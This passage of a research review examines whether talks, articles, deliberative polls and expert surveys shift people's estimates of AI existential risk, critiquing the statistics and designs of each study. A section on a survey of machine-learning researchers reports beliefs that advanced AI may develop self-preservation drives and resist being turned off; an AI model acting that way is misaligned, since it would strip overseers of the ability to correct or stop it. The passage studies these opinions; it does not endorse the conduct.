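Predicting only that rises and falls would be unequal leaves open what share of the changes would be rises, anywhere from 0% to 100%. Averaging over all of those shares with equal weight gives about 588 to 1, which is still strong evidence that the audience's answers rose. The correction matters more for the smaller groups, which Kestin and Soares formed by asking people how much they had heard about the subject before that day.

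| Prior familiarity | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change (points) | Reported ratio | Averaged ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 | 512 | 51 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 | 18 | 4.5 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 | 13 | 3.6 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 | 3,734 | 588 |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing at all and moved up.)

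Kestin and Soares call the downward movement among self-described experts noteworthy but tentative. Even "tentative" is too strong, because the finding rests on two people and a ratio of 1.3 to 1 is hardly any evidence.

### Who was in the room

Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise among all 129 people who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points (6.4 × 89 ÷ 129). To cancel the rise, those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average, which seems unlikely unless people left because they strongly disliked what they heard.

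The audience was also unusually alarmed before the event. Its mean estimate started at 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The assumption that nobody gets in the companies' way probably explains some of this gap, but surely not all of it. Before the event, 93% of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey, though only four of the 89 audience members were undergraduates. It's unclear whether a less alarmed audience would have changed its views more, because it had more room to move, or less, because people who choose not to attend such an event may be harder to persuade.

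Soares was also the speaker, the author of the book under discussion and the co-author of the study. These roles may have affected what the study emphasised, such as the jump in the median, but they don't make the rise suspect, because anyone can check the arithmetic from the published counts.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, since some answers would have changed anyway. The main AI Impacts poll gives a rough idea of how much this matters. After reading a short argument, 35% of its respondents changed their answer, close to the 39% at Harvard. But rises outnumbered falls by only four to three in the poll, compared with nearly five to one at Harvard. The two studies used different people and answer formats, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that something about the Harvard evening pushed answers upwards.

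### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, used the same design on people who had not sought out the subject. In December 2022, it recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people from an online panel, divided them into ten groups of 50, and gave each group one video or article. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) lists the material, which included a warning from Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a 500-word explainer from Vox.

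People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This 6.8-point rise is close to the one at Harvard, but it started from a much lower estimate, so the odds implied by the average rose more, by a factor of about 1.6 compared with 1.3 at Harvard.

The Observatory also asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction. After the video or article, 40% ranked AI higher or named it for the first time. This question came close to testing memory, since they had just heard about AI causing human extinction, and it's a little surprising that the other 60% didn't do the same. The scoring also counted people who ranked AI lower as showing no effect, so it couldn't detect a backlash. One reader of Otto's summary raised the same problem with the scoring of the percentages, and Otto replied that the full study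 also examined average changes. Another reader warned that the panel's members were unusually liberal and educated, and that the Observatory had not reweighted its sample to correct for it.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. Average estimates rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 points. The largest rise followed an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

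The Observatory suggests that trusted sources are more persuasive. More than 80% of readers and viewers expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News, and the Fox items raised concern the least. The risk estimates fit this explanation less well. The Fox video raised them by about 8 points, as much as the Economist article, while a second *Time* article raised them by only about 4, even though readers presumably trusted *Time* about equally both times.

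With 50 people per item, one person who goes from 10% to 90% raises the group's average by 1.6 points, so differences of a few points between items mean little. The items also differed in length, content and speaker. Readers of Otto's summary disagreed about why a CNN video had done so well in the first study. One credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, and another pointed out that most of the video was an interview with someone else.

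### What other recent studies add

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* is mainly about whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. To check that their survey could detect any change, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a separate group of 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. They kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

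These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 to 1. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio averaged over a range of possible effects, much like the 588 above. The readers also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37 to 1. The results were inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the outcome closest to existential risk.

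The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. Another 718 participants, who answered the same questions before and after reading neutral texts about AI, could have served as a comparison group, but the test of the Doomsday packet used only the answers of people who read it.

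Noah Wilson surveyed 100 people only after they had read a short text on AI risk. He asked whether the text had changed their concern, and 79% said they were more concerned. That is far above the share who raised their risk estimate at Harvard, and the method probably explains much of the gap. Concern is not the same as a risk estimate, and asking people how a text affected them encourages them to report an effect. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had extra reason to be polite. He nevertheless calls it a "definitive finding" that such texts can influence people.

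Studies of AI courses have mostly measured something other than concern about AI risk. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes a course in which students rated their confidence with AI in weeks 1 and 13, and it warns that without a control group, the ratings can't show that the teaching caused the change. *The World of AI* (2025) reports that first-year engineering students had more positive views of AI after a course. One survey question was how well the course had helped them overcome fears of losing jobs to AI. Learning about AI can therefore make people more or less worried, depending on the teacher, so a rise in concern isn't a reliable sign that an audience is informed.

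Research of this kind still lacks data on films. Nobody seems to have published a survey of viewers before and after they watched the documentary *The AI Doc*. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) describes a campus screening, after which a panel praised the film's range of voices but thought it amplified the hype.

### When the other side is on stage

In June 2023, an audience voted before and after a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing against the motion.

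The voting system failed at the end of the debate and the organisers collected the final votes by email, so a swing this small could easily reflect who replied. But there was clearly no large shift towards concern, even though two well-known advocates had argued for it. This fits the small AI Impacts poll, in which people who also read objections lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. At Harvard, Kestin put objections to Soares, but nobody on stage was there to argue the opposing side.

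### Why newcomers move more

The most interesting result from Harvard is that people who knew less beforehand raised their estimates more. The correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38, and Kestin and Soares put the odds of a correlation that strong, against none, at 923 to 1. (This ratio also uses the best-fitting value, so it too is flattering.)

The obvious explanation is learning. The newcomers were hearing arguments that the others had already taken into account.

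Starting estimates did not differ significantly between the groups, so the pattern probably isn't mainly due to people familiar with the topic starting high and having little room to go up. This ceiling effect may matter more for the question about global priorities, where 73% of the audience had already chosen the top answer.

Social pressure is harder to rule out. Newcomers may be quicker to go along with a speaker because they have no settled view to defend. Kestin and Soares reply that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that these people really changed their minds. But someone swayed only by a speaker's fluency would feel more confident too. Confidence rose most among those who had known only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot after one hour on a subject that divides specialists.

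People already familiar with the topic may also have had better counterarguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate objections such as the one about language models learning from human writing. This could explain why the talk didn't persuade them, but it explains less convincingly why two of them moved down, since they had presumably heard that objection before too.

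The measure of familiarity also has a problem, because Kestin and Soares asked about it only after the event. People who were surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known very little, while people who hadn't changed their minds might have decided that they already knew the material. The change in people's estimates would then partly determine how familiar they said they had been. Asking before the event would have avoided this.

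Experiments on other subjects give the learning explanation some support. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned about 1,900 people to write a story with an AI system about how a policy problem might affect their own lives, to read an expert's story on the same subject, or to write about something unrelated. When the subject was science funding, the personalised story changed the policy views of the least familiar participants by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did. Among the other participants, the difference was close to zero. Both stories favoured the same side, so the pressure to agree should have been similar. In a second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, less familiar people again appeared to change more, but the pattern was statistically clear only in comparison with the unrelated writing.

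Learning alone doesn't explain the Harvard results, though. Newcomers started level with the familiar group and tended to finish higher. If they had only been catching up, they should have started lower and finished level. Perhaps only newcomers who were already alarmed came to hear about human extinction. Or perhaps people who know the subject well have absorbed arguments both for and against a high risk, while the newcomers had so far heard mostly those for it. If so, the newcomers' estimates should fall as they hear more from the other side. A third survey a month later could have tested this, but Kestin and Soares report only the two from that evening.

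## Deliberative polls on AI policy

Unlike the Harvard audience, participants in a deliberative poll can hear both sides from speakers who believe what they are arguing. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run more than 150 such polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). Democracy Technologies, a website about public participation, credits the method with a role in constitutional changes in Mongolia. Fishkin's lab has run several polls on AI, mostly about its everyday uses.

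### How a deliberative poll works

In October 2023, the lab ran a forum with Meta, the company that owns Facebook and makes its own chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe it as four separate polls, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, on how AI chatbots should behave. The American one went like this:

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 said they would be interested in joining online discussions. The organisers invited 968 of these and kept the other 389 as a control group.
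2. In the first survey, people rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
3. Participants received a briefing with background and arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had vetted it.
4. They discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the queue to speak, nudged quiet people and intervened if anyone was rude.
5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of competing experts. Group discussions and expert sessions alternated over the weekend.
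6. Afterwards, 393 participants and 238 people in the control group took the second survey.

The control group lets researchers subtract the change that would have happened anyway:

effect of the event = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them. American participants' average rating of this proposal fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The average in the control group, which had no discussions, also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. The effect of the event was therefore about −0.6, and more than a third of the participants' drop was not due to the event. In a study without a control group, like the one at Harvard, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the discussion.

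### Which faults this removes and which it adds

Deliberative polling addresses the worst faults of a one-sided talk. Participants hear objections and replies, they can question people who disagree, and no single speaker has an hour to win them over.

Deliberative polling reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, so Chang and colleagues are generous in calling their participants "highly representative". Across the four countries, fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part, and YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which seems high for a cross-section of the public less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for an interest in technology.

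The control group isn't a perfect match either. About 74% of its members completed the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the discussions attended, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people willing to fill in another survey. Before the discussions, the two groups gave similar ratings in Brazil, Spain and the United States, but in Germany they differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals.

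The organisers also have a lot of power, because they choose the questions, the briefing and the experts. In this case, the committee that vetted the briefing also supplied many of the experts, so a blind spot in the committee would have affected both. The organisers asked participants that weekend which principles should guide chatbots when they deal with users. That is a reasonable question, but it assumes that companies will keep building chatbots. None of the 36 proposals that Chang and colleagues compared with the control group let participants say that companies should stop making AI more powerful.

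Small groups add social pressure, since it's harder to hold an unpopular opinion in front of a few people on a video call than in an anonymous survey. Because everyone gets the briefing, talks with other participants and hears from the experts, nobody can tell which of these changed people's minds. The second survey also comes soon after the event, so it can't show whether the new opinions last.

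### Colorado's AI Act

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67 people. Participants discussed proposals from Colorado's 2024 AI Act on subjects such as consumer rights, the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI, and the use of AI at work, in health care and in housing.

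The Act covered systems that help decide whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent these systems from discriminating, and developers had to report any discrimination they discovered to the state's Attorney General within 90 days, according to Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) adds that a company using such a system had to notify people before making an important decision about them and explain the decision afterwards.

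Rules like these suit deliberation because ordinary people can imagine being refused a loan and both sides have concrete arguments. Supporters said the Act would protect people from discrimination. Small businesses, schools and hospitals objected that it would punish them for bias in systems someone else built.

The poll is a poor guide to views on AI existential risk. The lab notes that the Act regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. A participant could change her mind about the Act's rules without changing her estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The Colorado sample was also very small. A percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with about 7 points for 202 people, so only a large difference between the state and the country would be detectable.

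The Act never took effect in the form that participants discussed. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in March a working group agreed on a replacement after two years of negotiations between businesses, hospitals, schools, consumer groups and investors. Informed public opinion was therefore at most one influence among many. According to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026), the new law gives people a right to ask for human review when an automated decision goes against them.

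### Optimism after Meta's forums

Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held further forums on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) in 2024 and on AI glasses in November 2025. A report by the lab (2026) compares how many participants thought, before and after each forum, that AI had a positive impact on their lives.

| Year | Country | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
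| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

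The share rose all ten times. If rises and falls were equally likely, that would happen about once in a thousand times, so something about these forums probably makes people more positive. It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from the discussion, because Chang and colleagues' comparison with the control group covers the proposals but not this question. That leaves no control-group change to subtract from the 2023 figures.

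The discussion clearly had some effect on participants' views of the proposals, but less than the before-and-after figures suggest. Of the 144 comparisons between participants and the control group (36 proposals in each of four countries), 30 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States, only four of the 36 were significant.

The optimism figures combine three questions, on whether AI has a positive impact on a person's everyday life, work environment and personal life, but none is about humanity's future. Someone who finds that a chatbot can write her tedious emails could answer more positively while also thinking that a later system might kill everyone.

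Greater optimism did not make people less supportive of rules. In the 2025 forum, support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%. In 2023, the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%. Participants seem to have become more aware of at least some of the technology's faults even as they came to like it more.

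Some opinions hardly changed. The average rating on whether governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public went from 4.05 to 4.25, which is indistinguishable from no change. Yet the share in favour rose from 32% to 39%, largely because the share who didn't know fell from 11% to 3%. A percentage can therefore rise because people have formed an opinion for the first time. This may also explain part of the rise in optimism, which the lab reports only in percentages.

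An average can also hide groups that became more worried. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban set out to look for differences in the 2023 answers by age, gender, education and income.

### Why these people became more optimistic

The most likely reason is that the topics differed. Meta's participants spent a weekend discussing questions such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, while the audiences in the previous section heard about human extinction. Chatbots are already useful to many people, whereas the case for AI existential risk is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Accurate information about chatbots could therefore make people more optimistic, even if accurate information about extinction risk makes them more alarmed.

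Many participants also used chatbots themselves. The share of Americans in the 2023 forum who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the surveys, with similar rises in the other three countries. In 2025, 57% of participants asked questions of a chatbot that the lab had loaded with the briefing materials, and the software that moderated their discussions also used AI. (*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether such a moderator can match the effects of meeting face to face.) The forum was therefore partly a demonstration of helpful AI. Schmidt and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot changed how people felt about chatbots but not about AI in general, which would fit a rise on questions about one's own life.

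Meta sponsored the forum, which makes it an obvious possible source of bias. In 2023, it chose the four countries, all of which had many Meta users. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forum as a way to add public feedback to the advice the company gets from experts. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggests, based on the results, that the industry could benefit from advertising campaigns that teach consumers about AI.

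The same suspicion applies to the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, which found that people became more concerned. Both organisations presumably got the result they hoped for, though this doesn't mean that either cheated. Meta's forums also produced findings that must have been unwelcome to a maker of chatbots and AI glasses, such as opposition to glasses that record on their own. A sponsor has more influence through its choice of subject, even when the researchers are honest. Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, complains in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group of people often decides behind closed doors how AI should behave. The forums do let the public take part, but the company still chooses what they discuss.

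Optimism also rose in Brazil and Nigeria, where more than three-quarters of participants were positive beforehand, so people were not simply drifting towards the middle. In the United States, participants in the 2025 forum were slightly less positive after deliberating than participants in the 2023 forum were before they started. The samples and subjects differed, so the comparison is rough, but two years of living with AI seem to have lowered Americans' optimism by more than either weekend forum raised it.

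An organiser could separate some of these explanations by briefing half of the groups on chatbots and the other half on superintelligence, then asking everyone about both. If the topic drives the change in views, the two halves' views should shift in different directions even though the sponsor is the same.

### Citizens' assemblies and extreme risks

A citizens' assembly also brings ordinary people together to learn about a subject and discuss it. Its main product is usually a set of joint recommendations, whereas a deliberative poll records each participant's views before and after the discussion. Assemblies are therefore more useful for advising legislators than for measuring whether participants changed their minds.

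In September 2026, KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* reported on an assembly of 40 people in Utah. Its headline quoted their advice to learn from experts, not lobbyists. That advice shows lawmakers whom these residents trust, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, written by the organisers of an online assembly, argues that skilled facilitators can make the format work cheaply online. The organisers want future rules to prevent harms such as discrimination, malicious use and threats to physical safety, which is closer to everyday regulation than to loss of control.

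A forum in November 2025 was more relevant to AI risk. It brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Stanford FSI, which houses the lab, describes these as systems designed to reason, plan and act on behalf of users. Arguments about losing control of AI are mostly about systems that can do these things. But the forum asked how companies should develop and deploy agents, so it too assumed that they would.

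The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland runs surveys without group discussion. Its questionnaire directly mentions concerns about the long-term dangers of AI and adds that other experts consider them exaggerated (Program for Public Consultation, 2024). The Program's later surveys found broad support for strong measures. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that majorities of both parties wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning AI weapons that can fire autonomously. In one closely contested Colorado district in July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans supported a federal agency to monitor new AI programs and anticipate problems, and the same shares wanted programs to pass a government test before release. Each survey measured respondents' views only once, so the results can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's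 mind.

A proper deliberative poll on AI existential risk would be difficult to set up fairly. The usual briefing lists arguments for and against a proposal, which works well for something like a pause in AI development but less well for a probability. Giving each side the same number of pages might suggest that extinction is about as likely as not, which most people on either side would reject. Including experts' estimates could anchor the answers, as may have happened when AI Impacts told people about the experts' 5%. The organisers could avoid some of these problems by focusing the discussion on policies and asking for a risk estimate before and after, without giving any numbers in the briefing.

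### Deliberation as a yardstick

People who disagree about AI risk will also disagree about which way an informed person's views should move. Hewitt and colleagues suggest judging how people change their minds instead of which way. If people change their minds because they have weighed both sides, the change is plausibly their own and not the result of manipulation. The effects of other kinds of persuasion can then be compared with changes made this way.

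An experiment with 4,088 Americans tested whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the way deliberative polls do. Participants talked to one of six AI models about a policy topic or, in the control group, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the conversations about policy tended to move average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had, while the conversations about travel did not. However, there was no sign that the chatbots brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, as deliberation had.

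None of the policy topics was AI risk. Thirty-four of the 65 proposals came from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and the rest concerned voting, energy, taxes and benefits. It is slightly awkward that a chatbot maker sponsored the forum that supplied about half of the standard for judging whether chatbots' influence on people is legitimate. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to match the standard, and they accept that some other form of influence might improve people's understanding more than a deliberative poll does.

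For AI risk, the standard would be most useful for deciding how much weight lawmakers should give to an informed public's wishes, and less useful for estimating the danger. A random sample of citizens can fairly decide how much risk they are willing to accept for the benefits of AI, but they won't learn from a weekend of discussion whether engineers can control a superintelligence when the experts on the panel don't know.

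## AI researchers and forecasters

AI researchers are harder to persuade than the public. Many have already heard the case for AI existential risk, and some have rejected it for years. Teaching them the arguments should make them more worried if they doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments well, but not if they know them and find them weak. Several teams have tested this by giving machine-learning specialists short readings and interviews, and by paying forecasters to debate the risk for two months.

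### A few minutes' reading

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% responded. Of the 111 people in his sample, two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and about ten were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

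Respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four randomly assigned short passages, and rated the statements again. In the first passage, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the worry that AI systems will not do what we want. In the second, Leopold Aschenbrenner vividly described the near future. In the third, Bill Joy warned mostly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, didn't mention existential risk and served as a baseline.

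Only 87 people got past the reading. Their answers drifted slightly towards concern, but none of the passages had a statistically significant effect.

Field thinks this resistance to very different passages supports the idea that experts hold robust worldviews, and that they may be defensive. His experiment was too small to show that. If the software divided people evenly, about 22 read each passage. Their answers varied so much that two groups' averages would have had to differ by about 0.7 points after reading for chance to be an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if one compares each person's answers before and after. Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines moved the American public's answers by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so Field would probably have missed an effect of that size. His respondents had also rated the same statements a few minutes earlier, and may have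 avoided changing their answers because people like to appear consistent.

Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four. Some objected to arguments that extend a trend into the future. One wrote that the same logic, applied to shrinking transistors, would imply that they eventually become smaller than physics allows. This respondent understood the argument, whether or not the objection is a good one to AI forecasts.

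### Tools, agents and the off switch

Field sorts his respondents' beliefs into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and take control, and they tend to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

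| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that beats the best human scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
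| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three professions gave similar answers about self-preservation but very different ones about the off switch. They seem to disagree more about whether an advanced AI would succeed in resisting being turned off than about whether it would try. This dispute is narrower than "tool or agent" suggests, and engineers might find it easier to investigate.

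At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned (77%) and that people overstate the risks (43%), since the two figures add up to 120%. These views are compatible, but the overlap means that the 77% in the last row is not a count of people who find the danger likely.

### Does ignorance explain the doubts?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. As evidence, his abstract states that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The paper's table contradicts this figure, showing that 37% knew at least a little about the idea, while the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The 21% are those who said they knew it well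 or fairly well.

The correlations are weaker than the conclusion implies. People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to say that others overstate the risks (r = −0.23) and less likely to trust the off switch (r = −0.30). Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the first answer and 9% in the second. Its correlation with the view that researchers should be concerned was close to zero (r = 0.09).

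The safety researchers may account for much of this pattern. They learned the vocabulary through their work, which they chose because they were worried about AI. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently seven of them rated the statements, out of 80 or 90 respondents. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, a rough calculation suggests that this gap alone would create a correlation of nearly −0.2 between familiarity and the answer about overstated risks, even if familiarity made no difference among the academics and engineers. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show whether the pattern depends on them.

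In the same data, respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced topic in machine learning, were more likely to say that powerful AI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). One could argue from this that people worry about AI because they don't know enough machine learning. I doubt many safety researchers would accept that argument, and sceptics have as much reason to reject the parallel argument that they are unconcerned because they don't know enough about AI safety.

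A weak link between knowing the concepts and being concerned could have three explanations. Learning the concepts may make people worried, worried people may seek out the literature, or people who find the first few pages unpersuasive may stop reading and never learn the vocabulary. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites Field as showing that experts disagree partly because of their varying exposure to the key considerations. It also lists estimates from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun has debated the subject in public with Yoshua Bengio, so a lack of exposure is very unlikely to explain his estimate.

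### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers rather than giving them something to read. Nearly all were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* lists the main subjects as the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend), instrumental incentives (much the same idea as instrumental convergence) and the researchers' interest in working on alignment. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar* adds some broader questions, such as which of their colleagues' beliefs about AI the researchers would like to change.

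The nine statements in Field's survey came from these interviews. He used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts and turned the most common ones into statements for respondents to agree or disagree with. The objections included that the danger is too remote, that we can switch AI off, that AI systems are only tools, and that present methods won't lead to AI that outperforms the best scientists. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought present methods could lead to such AI.

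According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred texts written by and for people in their field, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This fits the good ratings for Russell's passage, though respondents may have been reacting to his reputation. It also suggests that when campaigners give researchers a philosophical essay, the response may reflect the researchers' taste in essays more than their openness to the argument.

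The interviewers followed up after five or six months, which few studies of this subject do. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) tried to predict which conversations would have lasting effects from facts such as a researcher's background. Gates called the analysis a "messy process" and gave up on publishing the working, so its conclusions are best treated as an experienced interviewer's hunches. The interviews also had no comparison group, and news about AI during those months may have changed some minds regardless of the conversations.

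### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave people much longer to change each other's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. They were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and they took part between June and October 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the specialists were meant to bring knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, while competition between teams for money would push everyone towards good answers. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

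The AI experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. The experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks, but the gap was widest for AI.

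Forecasts about 2100 could not be rewarded for accuracy in 2022. In their published analysis, the organisers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others would be. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't favour either side, because a superforecaster who forecasts 0.38% for 2100 faces just as little risk of embarrassment.

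The experts' and superforecasters' shorter-term forecasts don't settle the dispute either. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. This weakens the argument that everyone should defer to the superforecasters because of their record, but it doesn't show that the experts are right about the next 75 years, since the results cover only three.

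Critics had a simpler explanation for the stalemate, which was that participants had too little exposure to the arguments and to experts. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thought many of them had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while discussing dozens of other questions. One participant complained that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, more time with better advocates should bring the groups together.

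### Eighty hours with the other side

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with the adversarial collaboration that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. Eleven of the 22 participants, including nine superforecasters, were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this second group.

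Participants were paid hourly for up to ten hours a week. Rosenberg and colleagues report a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group, so Karger's recollection of 50 to 100 hours fits the sceptics better. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators intervened when people became combative.

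The organisers asked the sceptics to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent course in scepticism, so the project is a good test of whether the sceptics lacked information but a weaker test of whether the concerned group did.

| Estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
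|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

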